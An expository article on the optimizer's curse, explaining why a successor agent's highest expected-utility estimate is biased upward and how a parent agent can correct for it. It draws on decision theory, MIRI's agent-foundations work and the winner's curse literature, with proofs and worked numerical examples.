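# The optimizer's curse in a successor's maximized expected-utility estimates

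## A parent, a successor and a reported value

The optimizer's curse is a bias that arises when a decision maker estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value. Picking the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated, so on average the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even when the errors on any single option average out to zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced the idea to decision analysis. The curse is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

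*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay for general readers, opens with a story from Smith and Winkler's paper. A team of analysts recommends an investment to an executive and tells her it has a large expected return. The analysis looks fair to her, but she is still sceptical, and she has to decide whether to act on the recommendation.

The same situation arises wherever one agent hands a decision to another. Here, the successor is the agent that evaluates the options and picks one, and the parent is the agent that decides whether to accept that choice. The names come from the theory of self-modifying agents, in which the successor may be a new program that the parent has written, or the parent's own code after a rewrite. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the pair as a special case of the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party acts on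 another's behalf. The parent decides exactly what successor to build, which in one sense gives it all the power, but the successor is much more intelligent and so in another sense has all the power itself.

A successor with noisy estimates will tend to report too high a value for its top-ranked option, even if it is perfectly honest and has exactly the parent's preferences. The optimizer's curse is therefore separate from the problem of successors with the wrong goals, which accounts for much of the worry in that literature. Demski and Garrabrant class the curse as the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. They distinguish it from the adversarial form, in which an agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

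### True value, estimate and outcome

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an option has a 0.7 probability of an outcome with utility 10 and a 0.3 probability of an outcome with utility 0, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

A real agent has to estimate the 0.7 probability from evidence in limited time. It may arrive at 0.8, which gives an expected utility of 8. The option then has a true value of 7, an estimated value of 8, and an outcome that will be either 10 or 0.

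Smith and Winkler define the true value as the expected utility one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate is the result of a limited study. They give the example of a $50,000 consulting job on a question that might cost millions to answer fully. Ben-Haim (2019) reprints their definition of the true value in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

An option's true value is the expected utility that the parent would assign to it after unlimited analysis of the evidence. "True" is a slightly unfortunate word for this. Smith and Winkler mention in a footnote Tani's 1978 objection that such a value is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows, but they kept the word because it seemed natural and other authors already used it. Tani's point still matters when two agents are involved, because we have to specify whose value we mean. A parent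 with different evidence could assign the same option a different true value, and neither parent would be mistaken.

Distinguishing an option's true value from its outcome separates bad luck from bad estimation. If an option with a true value of 7 yields 0, the result was bad luck, and the analysis behind it may have been faultless. An estimate of 8 for that option was too high by 1, whatever the outcome. Under uncertainty, the true value of a recommended option typically never becomes known, as Smith and Winkler point out, and one outcome is weak evidence about whether the estimate was inflated. A parent that accepts many recommendations can compare the average outcome with the average estimate, but one that makes a single large decision has to reason about the bias in advance.

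### Why the parent cannot redo the calculation

A parent that could repeat all of the successor's work to check its answer would have had little reason to hand that work over.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that a parent cannot check what a smarter successor would do in every scenario. If it could, it would already know all of the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. They credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with naming this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

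So the parent's trust has to rest on general properties of the successor. People rely on this kind of trust all the time. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city and leaves the individual steps to her future self. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible continuations, which gave them good reason to conclude that it would try to win and would be competent at it.

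Yudkowsky's formal version of the principle is that a parent should refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". For example, the parent may try to prove "for every observation and every action, if the successor takes that action after that observation, then the action is at least as good as the default", but not "the successor will take action 7, and action 7 is good".

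Standard decision theory has trouble expressing any of this. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on the subject, lists expected utility maximization as a framework that fails to reflect the Vingean principle. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this is because Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows exactly which policy that future self will follow.

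The same assumption would also remove much of the optimizer's curse. A logically omniscient parent would immediately know the true value of every option, since a true value is what unlimited analysis of its evidence yields, so it would not need a successor's estimates. Limits on how much an agent can compute cause both the noise in those estimates and the parent's inability to predict its successor. A parent that needs a successor because of those limits should therefore expect some noise in what the successor reports.

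The principle rules out predicting all of the successor's choices in advance, but still allows the parent to examine one option closely after the successor has named it. That examination would be another limited study with errors of its own. It is also impossible if the parent must approve the successor's design before the successor has chosen anything.

### The suggester-verifier agent

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that does not need to predict or repeat the search done by its cleverest part. The agent makes one observation, o, and takes one action, a, each from a finite set. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. Its definition contains essentially everything the agent believes about its environment. The agent uses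 this definition, written in the language of set theory, to check proofs about EU, and never has to calculate EU for a particular o and a.

An action in this model includes the internal state the agent will have afterwards. Replacing its own code with another program is therefore an action like any other, and the model needs no special rule for building a successor.

The agent starts with a fallback, a policy that assigns a default action to every observation. Fallenstein and Soares suggest that "do nothing" will serve, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The agent also has a suggester, an intelligent component that it does not fully trust. After each observation the suggester returns either an error value or an action a together with a formal proof, in some fixed theory such as the standard axioms of set theory, of this sentence:

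EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

Fallenstein and Soares call a sentence of this form a target theorem. They take the term from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. A trusted proof checker then examines the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, or if the suggester returned the error value, it takes the fallback action.

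It is easy to see why the design does at least as well as its fallback. Either the agent takes the fallback action, and the two are equal, or it takes an action for which it holds a valid proof of the inequality. The argument needs only that the theorems of the chosen theory are true. The suggester can be brilliant, erratic or even hostile without breaking the guarantee, because none of its reasoning counts until it comes in the form of a proof. (Whether a parent can prove the same thing about a successor's proof checker is a harder matter, because of Gödel's and Löb's theorems.)

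Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, restates the design with the agent as a node in a diagram of causes and effects. He calls an agent of this kind a meliorizer, since all it seeks is an improvement on its fallback. His target theorem compares two conditional expectations:

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := fallback(o))]

The "do" marks an intervention, so the formula compares setting the action to a with setting it to the default, given the same observation. Soares's verbal description requires a proof that the action gives *more* expected utility than the default, but the formula also allows a tie.

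This rule is relevant to the optimizer's curse because the actions on the two sides of the inequality were chosen differently. The suggester found the action on the left by searching, possibly through a vast number of candidates. The fallback action on the right was in place before the search began, and its value was not among those the search compared.

This difference in history does no harm when the proof is valid, because the number of candidates the suggester discarded does not affect whether the inequality is true. A weaker rule, under which the parent accepts a if its *estimated* value is at least the fallback's value, is tilted toward acceptance. A candidate with a large positive error is more likely to win the search and reach the comparison, and the fallback has not gone through a comparable selection. The size of the tilt depends on the number of candidates and the noise in the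 estimates. It would be smaller if the parent had chosen its fallback in an earlier search and still relied on the estimate from that search, since both estimates would then be inflated.

In the suggester-verifier design, the suggester can return any action that provably matches the fallback, even if it isn't the best action it can find. The successor in the rest of the problem instead ranks all of its options by their estimates and returns the top one, called the selected option.

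### Three kinds of report

A parent can receive quite different claims along with a selected option. The simplest is a point estimate, a single figure such as "this option is worth about 2", with no indication of how far off it might be. The optimizer's curse applies most directly to this kind of estimate.

The successor could instead give a statistical lower bound, such as "with 95% confidence, this option is worth at least 0.4". The 95% is the method's coverage, the share of its bounds that are true over many uses. Statisticians usually calculate coverage for an option they fixed before looking at the data. If the successor computes a bound for each of its options and reports only the winner's, the 95% may no longer be right.

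The successor could instead give a formal proof that EU(o, a) is at least some number c. This lower bound has no error rate. If the axioms are true and the proof is valid, it holds however many other options the successor looked at first. The target theorem has a similar form, with the fallback's expected utility in place of c. But EU is only as good as the world model used to define it, so a valid proof can still lead the parent to a bad action if that model is bad.

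How much the parent needs from a report depends on what it has to decide. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, distinguishes finding the best treatment from estimating how good it is. An organisation that has already decided to adopt one of the treatments can concentrate on finding the best, but one that must justify deploying anything at all also needs an accurate estimate of the winner's value. The parent needs both because it can always reject the proposal and use its fallback. It has to know whether the top option is good enough to accept, which a correct ranking alone doesn't show.

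### Ten options and a fallback

In a small example, the successor has ten options. Their true values, μ₁ to μ₁₀, are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution represents the parent's ignorance before any analysis. Most options are probably middling, a few are good and a few are bad, but the parent can't tell which are which.

The successor studies each option and arrives at an estimate

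Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where the error εᵢ is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent of each other and of the true values. Each estimate taken alone is therefore unbiased, in the sense that whatever the true value of the option, the errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the study. The noise is considerable all the same, since the errors vary as much as the true values do.

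The successor selects the option with the highest Vᵢ and reports that option and its estimate. It does not report the other nine estimates.

The parent also has a fallback that it knows is worth exactly 0.8 in one version of the example and 1.5 in the other. An average option is worth 0, and a negative value only means worse than average, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Normal draws are unbounded, so the example does not strictly fit the 0-to-1 scale of Fallenstein and Soares, but the effect of selection does not depend on that scale. The parent has to choose between the selected option and the fallback, and it wants whichever has the higher true value.

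## Why the highest estimate is too high on average

Each of the successor's ten estimates is unbiased, but the one it reports can still be too high on average because the successor uses the estimates themselves to choose which option to report. If the parent had asked about option 4 in advance, the reported estimate for option 4 would be unbiased. Smith and Winkler proved that if every estimate is unbiased given the true values, the selected option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

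### The proof

Let s be the selected option and b the option with the highest true value. The successor knows which option is s, but nobody knows which is b. The disappointment is V(s) − μ(s), the selected option's estimate minus its true value.

First, no option has a higher true value than b, so μ(s) is at most μ(b). Replacing μ(s) with μ(b) can therefore only make the difference smaller:

V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b)

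Second, the successor picked s because it had the highest estimate, so V(s) is at least V(b). Replacing V(s) with V(b) can again only make the difference smaller:

V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The last expression is the error in the estimate of b. The true values alone determine which option is b, so this error averages zero, like that of any option named in advance. The disappointment is never smaller than this error, so the average disappointment is at least zero.

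A case with two options shows where the excess comes from. Suppose A is worth 5 and B is worth 4, and each estimate is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability and independently. There are four equally likely results:

| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Selected | True value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | A | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | A | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | B | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | A | 5 | −2 |

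The average disappointment is 1. If the successor always reported A, the two estimates of 7 would cancel the two estimates of 3. But in the third row A's estimate is too low and B's is too high, so the successor switches to B, and an overestimate of 2 replaces an underestimate of 2.

The proof requires the errors to average zero for given true values. The errors need not be normal or independent, and some estimates can be more accurate than others. A successor that reports exact conditional expectations given its evidence does not meet the zero-average condition, and its highest estimate is not too high on average.

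The inequality is strict if there is any chance that another option's estimate exceeds b's. A tie that the successor breaks in favour of a worse option has the same effect. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes the condition as a chance of making a wrong choice. That description works when one option is better than all the others, but it fails when all the true values are equal, because the disappointment is then at its largest even though no choice is wrong.

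The result also holds for actual outcomes, so over many decisions the average gap between the value the successor reported and the value the parent got will approach the expected disappointment.

### How large the bias is

The simplest case to calculate is one where all the options have the same true value and the errors are independent and standard normal. The successor then selects the option with the largest error, so its estimate for that option is too high unless every error is negative. With ten options, the chance that all the errors are negative is only 1 in 1,024.

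Ben-Haim derives the distribution of this maximum. The largest of n independent estimates is below some value v only if all n of them are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that a single estimate is below v. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected disappointment:

| Number of options, n | Expected disappointment | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
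| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

These figures are in units of the errors' standard deviation. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the expected disappointment with ten equally good options is 7.7. The level of the true values makes no difference, so the expected disappointment is the same whether the options are all worth 0 or all worth 100.

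The last column is a standard approximation for large n. It is well above the exact figure for every n in the table, but the ratio of the two approaches 1 as n grows. The bias grows slowly at large n, which helps a parent whose successor searches very widely. Going from ten options to a million, a factor of 100,000, only about triples the bias. But the bias rises fastest over the first few options and already reaches 0.85 with three, so a parent can't assume the bias is negligible just because its successor looked at only a handful.

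### When the true values differ

Smith and Winkler call the case where all options have the same true value "in a sense, the worst possible case". If one option is much better than the rest, it will usually have the highest estimate whatever its error is, so the successor will report it about as often with a negative error as with a positive one. If it always has the highest estimate, the average disappointment is zero.

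Smith and Winkler measured how the bias changes with the separation between options, using three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The numbers in their 2006 paper are wrong because of a simulation mistake, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out to them. Their 2007 paper, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 when Δ is 0, 0.54 when it is 1, 0.21 when it is 2 and 0.07 when it is 3. The bias falls as the options spread apart, but considerably more slowly than the original figure showed. The old numbers still circulate; Ben-Haim's notes, for example, reproduce the original figure.

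The correction also lists the probability that the successor picks the truly best option, which is 0.73 at a separation of 1 and 0.92 at a separation of 2. So at a separation of 1, the successor usually picks the best option but still overstates the value of its choice by more than half a standard deviation on average. Part of this overstatement comes from cases where it picks the wrong option, and the rest comes from cases where it picks the right one, because the best option is more likely to be chosen when the error in its estimate is positive.

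### The ten-option example at face value

In the running example, each estimate is the sum of a true value and an independent error. Both have variance 1, so the estimate has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten such estimates averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18.

On average, half of that 2.18 is error. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error with the same distribution, so someone who sees only the sum has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other. The selected option's average true value is therefore about 1.09, and the expected disappointment is also 1.09. This is less than the 1.54 for ten equal options, as expected when the true values differ.

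Suppose first that the fallback is worth 0.8. A parent that takes a report of 2.18 at face value expects to gain 1.38 by accepting. It gains only 0.29 on average, but accepting is still the right decision.

Suppose the fallback is worth 1.5. The parent sees a report of 2.18, accepts the option, and gives up 1.5 for something worth 1.09 on average. It expected to gain 0.68 but loses about 0.41 on average.

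The parent would also lose 0.41 on average by accepting every report. A slightly more careful parent would accept only reports above 1.5. It would turn down roughly the lowest fifth of the reports and still lose about 0.27 on each one it accepted. Comparing each report with the fallback helps a little, but the reports are inflated, so the parent still accepts far too often.

The successor was right to choose the option with the highest estimate. All ten estimates are equally reliable and the parent knew nothing beforehand that distinguished the options, so the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value. An option picked at random would be worth 0 on average, while the selected option is worth 1.09 on average. With perfect estimates, the successor would always find the best of the ten, which is worth 1.54 on average. The difference of 0.45 is due to noise in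 the estimates, and correcting the reported number can't recover it. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) likewise says that, in general, the optimizer's decisions needn't be bad, but a naive estimate of their value will be too optimistic.

The error in the example is comparing the 2.18 directly with the fallback's value of 1.5, which did not come from the search. The parent would first have to reduce the 2.18, as shrinkage does.

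For a typical report of 2.18, the bias changes the parent's decision only if the fallback is worth between 1.09 and 2.18. If the fallback is worth less, the parent would accept the proposal even after correcting for the bias, and if it is worth more, the parent would reject the proposal anyway.

### Errors that the options share

The figures so far are for a successor that makes a separate error about each option. In practice, its estimates will often share assumptions. Smith and Winkler give the example of a study that evaluates several ways to develop an oil field using the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good.

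Shared errors reduce the bias. Smith and Winkler show this with two options of equal true value, where each estimate is equally likely to be high or low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, so the selected option's estimate is high 75% of the time and low 25%, for an average overestimate of half the fixed amount. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. Negative correlation increases the bias, because if one estimate is always high when the other is low, the successor reports the high one every time.

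The same reasoning applies to normal errors that are the sum of a part common to all the options and a part specific to each. The common part raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't affect which option wins, and it averages zero in the report. Only the specific part contributes to the bias. If the common part accounts for three quarters of the error variance, the specific part has half the original standard deviation, and the disappointment for ten equal options falls from 1.54 to 0.77.

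The shared error averages to zero over many possible world models, but the parent may have only one successor with one world model. The shared error in that successor's report can be large in any single decision. If the world model overstates every option's value by 1, all ten estimates are 1 too high, and that error doesn't cancel when the parent compares the winner with a fallback whose value it knows independently.

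### When the highest estimate is the wrong choice

Choosing the highest estimate was the best policy in the ten-option example because all the estimates were equally noisy. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the curse can lead to a worse choice as well as inflate the reported value.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with two numbers. The first is the number of coins in the box plus noise, and the second, B, determines how large the noise can be. The noise is one roll of a B-sided die minus another. One box is labeled 50 with B = 1, so there is no noise and it contains exactly 50 coins. The other nine have B = 20, and their first numbers are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

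The commenter generated all nine noisy boxes from a true count of 45, so picking the box marked 60, which looks best, means getting 45 coins instead of the 50 in the reliable box. Five of the nine noisy boxes show a higher number than the reliable box, but all five hold fewer coins.

With nine noisy boxes, it is not surprising that one shows a number 15 too high. The more the noise varies between options, the more options reach the top of the ranking because their estimates are unreliable. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, describe the same effect among people, where the very best results can indicate an unreliable measure of ability and the most able person may rank a little lower.

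The theorem still holds in such cases, since the proof doesn't require equal noise. In the ten-option example, the parent could accept the successor's choice and distrust only the estimate attached to it. But if the noise is unequal and the successor ranks its options by raw estimates, the parent has reason to distrust the choice too. It can't correct the choice from the report alone, because the report leaves out the other options. The successor would have to account for the noise before ranking them.

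A successor's estimates may be quite accurate for small changes to what it already does, but may be little better than guesses for radically new plans. When it compares the two, it will choose the new plans more often than it should.

### A bound for any rule of selection

All these calculations assume that the successor selects the option with the highest estimate. But a parent may not know its successor's exact selection rule, or the rule may be too complicated to analyse. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) found a limit on the bias that holds for any rule.

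They were thinking of a data analyst who could calculate many statistics from a dataset and who decides which one to report after looking at the data. In one of their examples, an analyst measures the correlation between weight loss and each of 2,000 genes, then reports the gene with the strongest correlation. In the terms used here, the statistics are the estimates and the analyst is the successor.

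The bound uses mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Write T for the successor's choice, V for the whole list of estimates, and I(T; V) for the mutual information between them, with the true values held fixed. If σ is the scale of the errors, then

|average of V(T) − μ(T)| ≤ σ √(2 I(T; V))

For normal errors, σ is the standard deviation. The bound also covers other errors whose extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with that σ, a condition that Russo and Zou define precisely and that all bounded errors meet.

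Selection can bias the report only to the extent that the choice depends on the noise. If the successor chooses without regard to the estimates, the mutual information between its choice and the estimates is zero, and so is the bias. Russo and Zou point out that a choice can also depend heavily on the data without causing bias. For example, an analyst who has normal measurements of many quantities and picks the one whose measurements vary the most gets an unbiased estimate of its mean, because the sample variance of normal data is independent of the sample mean.

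At the other extreme, a successor that picks the highest of n estimates with equal true values and independent errors is equally likely to pick any option. The mutual information is then ln n, the largest value it can have with n options, and the bound becomes σ √(2 ln n), the last column of the earlier table. For ten options, the bound is 2.15 and the exact bias is 1.54, so the bound is about 40% too high. The gap closes slowly as n increases, and the bound is still about 8% too high for a million options.

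The bound also falls when the true values differ, because noise in the estimates then has less influence on the choice. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates in which one option was truly better than the other 999, and found that both the bound and the actual bias fell as that option's advantage grew. But the bound can be quite loose in such cases. For Smith and Winkler's three options at a separation of 2, the bound is about 0.76, while the corrected disappointment is 0.21.

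For a parent, the result may be useful mainly because it requires so little knowledge of the successor. A parent that knows the number of options, n, and the scale of the errors, σ, can bound the average bias by σ √(2 ln n), whatever rule the successor uses to select an option. A single report can still be off by more. The parent must also count every option the successor could have picked, and that number may be astronomical if the successor searches through programs or long plans. The parent may also have to rely on the successor for the value of σ.

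Russo and Zou also suggest reducing the bias by adding randomness to the choice. If the successor picks at random from the top three of ten equal options, the average disappointment falls from 1.54 to about 1.07, and the true value of its choice stays the same. In the running example, however, the successor would often pass over its best option, and the average true value of its choice would drop from 1.09 to about 0.75. The parent would get a more accurate report about a worse option, which isn't worthwhile if it can correct the original report by other means.

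### Where the idea came from, and the winner's curse

The oldest branch of this literature is about oil auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield. They had noticed oil companies earning less than they intended from Gulf of Mexico drilling rights won in sealed auctions. Their explanation was that experts' estimates of a tract's value vary widely, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to win.

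Smith and Winkler cite this article and two later works that don't involve auctions. A short 1974 note by K. C. Brown discusses the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects. A 1984 paper by Harrison and March discusses what they called postdecision surprise, the difference between what a decision maker gets and what was estimated. Smith and Winkler adopted that term and gave the curse its present name in 2006.

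Gelman's July 2026 post describes a parallel discovery in a 2007 paper he published with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. The paper is about decision trees in which chance puts the decision maker in one of many situations, and she then chooses between two options. If she estimates both options in each situation, picks the higher estimate and averages the results, she overestimates the value of the whole tree. Averaging over many situations does not remove the overestimate, because the estimate is too high on average in each of them. With two equal options and independent normal errors, she overvalues the whole tree by 0.56 standard deviations, however many branches it has. A parent would face this version of the problem when its successor reports the value of a long plan with many future choices.

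Gelman says that the two groups worked independently and that Smith and Winkler made a much better case for the problem's importance. He counts only three citations of his own paper, *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, in nearly twenty years, and suspects that its dry title was part of the reason.

The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse have much the same mathematics, and people often mix them up. In the auctions Thaler describes, many bidders each estimate the value of one object, which is worth the same to all of them. In the optimizer's curse, one agent estimates the values of many options. Ten bidders' unbiased estimates of one object are mathematically the same as one agent's unbiased estimates of ten options with equal true values.

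Unlike the optimizer's curse, an auction involves rivals and a price. Thaler distinguishes two ways a winner can be cursed. The winner may pay more than the object is worth and lose money, or may make less profit than expected. Only the second has a direct counterpart in the optimizer's curse, where there is no seller to pay. A parent can still lose by accepting a proposal, but its loss is the value of the fallback it gave up. When a company has more rivals in an auction, it must bid higher to win, but winning is also a stronger sign that it overestimated the object's value. Thaler notes that working out the best bid is not trivial.

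In an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The theorem assumes unbiased estimates, but here the effect of selecting the highest bid was strong enough to overcome a substantial downward bias. So even if a successor's estimates are too low on average, its parent cannot assume that the highest one is too low.

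The evidence from real auctions is less clear. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. He also cites a second study of the same sales, which used different assumptions about prices and discount rates and found that the companies made a profit. Even in the second study, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

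Thaler advises bidders to distinguish what an object is worth given their prior information from what it is worth given that they won the auction. The parent is in a similar position, since it sees one estimate and knows that this estimate was the highest. The successor saw every estimate, so it is much better placed to work out how far off the highest one is likely to be.

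## When a better-informed successor's estimate needs no discount

Suppose the successor starts from the same probabilities as the parent, studies the ten options, and calculates the expected utility of each given everything it has learned. It then picks the option with the highest estimate and reports that estimate. The parent should take the estimate at face value, even though it is the highest of ten and the parent has seen none of the evidence.

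### The argument from iterated expectations

Write e for everything the successor has learned. Its figure for option i is

Rᵢ = E[μᵢ | e]

which is the expected true value of the option given e, calculated with the parent's own probabilities.

The evidence determines all ten figures, so it also determines which option has the highest one. For any particular e, then, s is one particular option, and its expected true value is the figure that the successor calculated for it:

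E[μ(s) | e] = R(s)

The parent doesn't know e, but this equation is true for every e that the successor might have seen. Averaging both sides over all of them gives

E[μ(s)] = E[R(s)]

so the expected disappointment is zero. The averaging step is the law of iterated expectations. If you average the expected values you might arrive at after learning something, you get the expected value you have now.

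The parent can also rely on each individual report. Suppose the successor reports "option 4, worth 1.2". Whatever evidence led to that report, the expected true value of option 4 given that evidence is 1.2, so it is still 1.2 when the parent knows only the report. This holds for any number of options.

In the running example, a successor that follows this procedure halves each raw estimate before reporting it, because on average half of the estimate is error. Its highest reported estimate then averages 1.09, as does the true value of the option it picks. With a million options, the highest raw estimate would average about 6.9, and both the reported estimate and the option's true value would average about 3.4.

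A single report can still be far from the true value. After one study, the true value of an option has a standard deviation of about 0.71 around the successor's figure. The parent should expect some error but has no reason to expect it in one direction rather than the other.

This doesn't contradict Smith and Winkler's theorem, because the successor's halved figures fail its condition that the errors average zero for any given true value. An option truly worth 2 gets raw estimates that average 2, so its halved figures average only 1. The halved figures understate the good options and overstate the bad ones. However, their errors average zero for any given *figure*, which is what the parent needs because it sees only the figure, not the true value.

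Unless an estimate R of a true value μ is perfect, its error D = R − μ can't average zero both for every value of R and for every value of μ. If it did, R × D and μ × D would both average zero. Their difference, (R − μ) × D = D², would then also average zero, which is possible only if there is no error.

### What the parent gains from better information

Before hearing from the successor, the parent estimates that each of the ten options is worth 0, but it expects the successor to report about 1.09 for the best one. That whole gap is the value of the successor's information, and none of it is inflation.

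The parent should expect the successor's highest estimate to be at least as high as the parent's own estimate for its best option, and usually higher. The successor's highest estimate can't be lower than its estimate for that option, which the parent expects to equal its own on average. This is a standard result about the value of information. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) connects it with a large literature on when it is worth learning more before deciding, which grew out of a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

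Comparing the report with the parent's prior estimate measures how useful the successor's information is, while comparing it with the selected option's true value measures bias. The two comparisons are easy to confuse. With raw estimates, the report averages 2.18, of which 1.09 is information and 1.09 is bias. If the parent marked every report down to its prior estimate of 0, it would discard the information along with the bias.

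Suppose the fallback is worth 1.5 and the parent accepts every report above that value. With raw reports, the parent loses about 0.27 on average each time it accepts one. If the successor reports conditional expectations instead, the parent rejects about 84% of them and gains about 0.26 on average each time it accepts one, so consulting the successor is worth about 0.04 on average. This gain is small because the fallback is already better than the typical winner. With a fallback worth 0.8, it rises to about 0.34.

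A difference in evidence, however large, therefore does not cause an optimizer's curse. This argument also assumes that the successor combines its data with a prior, that the prior is the parent's, that the calculation is exact, and that nobody filters the evidence before it goes into the report. Real successors may violate all of these assumptions.

### Leaving out the prior, or using a different one

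A successor that reports raw estimates has left out the prior, with the results described earlier. This has the same effect as assuming a prior so wide that it has no influence on the estimate, so it is an extreme case of having a different prior from the parent.

For a milder case, suppose the successor thinks true values have variance 4, while the parent thinks they have variance 1. They agree that the average option is worth 0 and that the errors have variance 1. The successor believes four fifths of the variance in its estimates comes from the true values, so it keeps four fifths of each estimate. When the winning raw estimate is 2.18, it reports 1.74. The parent would keep half of the same raw estimate and expect 1.09.

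The successor has calculated correctly and hidden nothing, but the parent should still expect the option to be worth 0.65 less than the successor reports. This overstatement comes entirely from selection, since the successor's estimate for an option named in advance would average 0, as the parent expects.

A successor with a narrower prior than the parent's discounts its estimates too much. If it assumes a prior variance of 0.25, it keeps one fifth of each estimate and reports 0.44 for an option that the parent should value at 1.09. A parent with a fallback worth 0.8 would then wrongly reject the option.

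The parent can undo the difference if it knows what the successor assumed. It divides 1.74 by 0.8 to recover the raw estimate of 2.18, then halves it. Without that knowledge, it can't tell which of several successors it is dealing with:

| Successor's prior variance | Variance of the errors | Raw estimate behind a report of 1.74 | What the parent should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.48 | 1.74 |
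| 4 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| no prior | 1 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.48 | 0.70 |

If the fallback is worth 1.5, the parent should accept the report only in the top row. If the fallback is worth 0.8, the parent should reject the report only in the bottom row.

In all four cases the successor picks the option that the parent would have picked from the same data, because it shrinks every estimate by the same factor. If its prior is more favourable to some options than to others, it may pick a different option, and correcting the reported figure won't show which one the parent would have preferred.

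Differing priors can produce the curse even without any data. Suppose the parent thinks all ten options are worth 0, and the successor has its own opinion of each, scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the parent thinks these opinions are unrelated to the truth, it should still value the successor's top choice at 0, though the successor will report 1.54 for it on average. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, describes this mechanism in agents that try to choose the action most likely to succeed. He argues that it also leads them to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes.

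The successor may also misjudge how noisy its data are. If it has the parent's prior but thinks the error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1, it again keeps four fifths of each estimate and reports 1.74. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, notes that agents give too much weight to information when they overestimate its precision and too little when they underestimate it. As a result, they tend to overestimate the precision of their final estimate, and to do so more as they get more data. So a parent can't assume that a successor with a lot of data will be less prone to this error.

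### Inexact computation and selective evidence

Suppose now that the successor has the right prior and the right noise level, but can only approximate the conditional expectations, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 0.5 in each. The exact expectations have variance 0.5 and the computing errors have variance 0.25, so computing error makes up a third of the variance in the calculated figures. The highest calculated figure averages 1.33, but the option the successor picks is worth 0.89 on average.

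The optimizer's curse has returned, with an expected disappointment of 0.44. The chosen option is also worth 0.20 less on average than the 1.09 that exact calculation would have achieved. A successor that knows how inaccurate its arithmetic is can treat each result as noisy data and reduce it by a third. This removes the bias but can't recover the lost 0.20.

This premise is the hardest one to meet, because it requires the logical omniscience that real agents lack.

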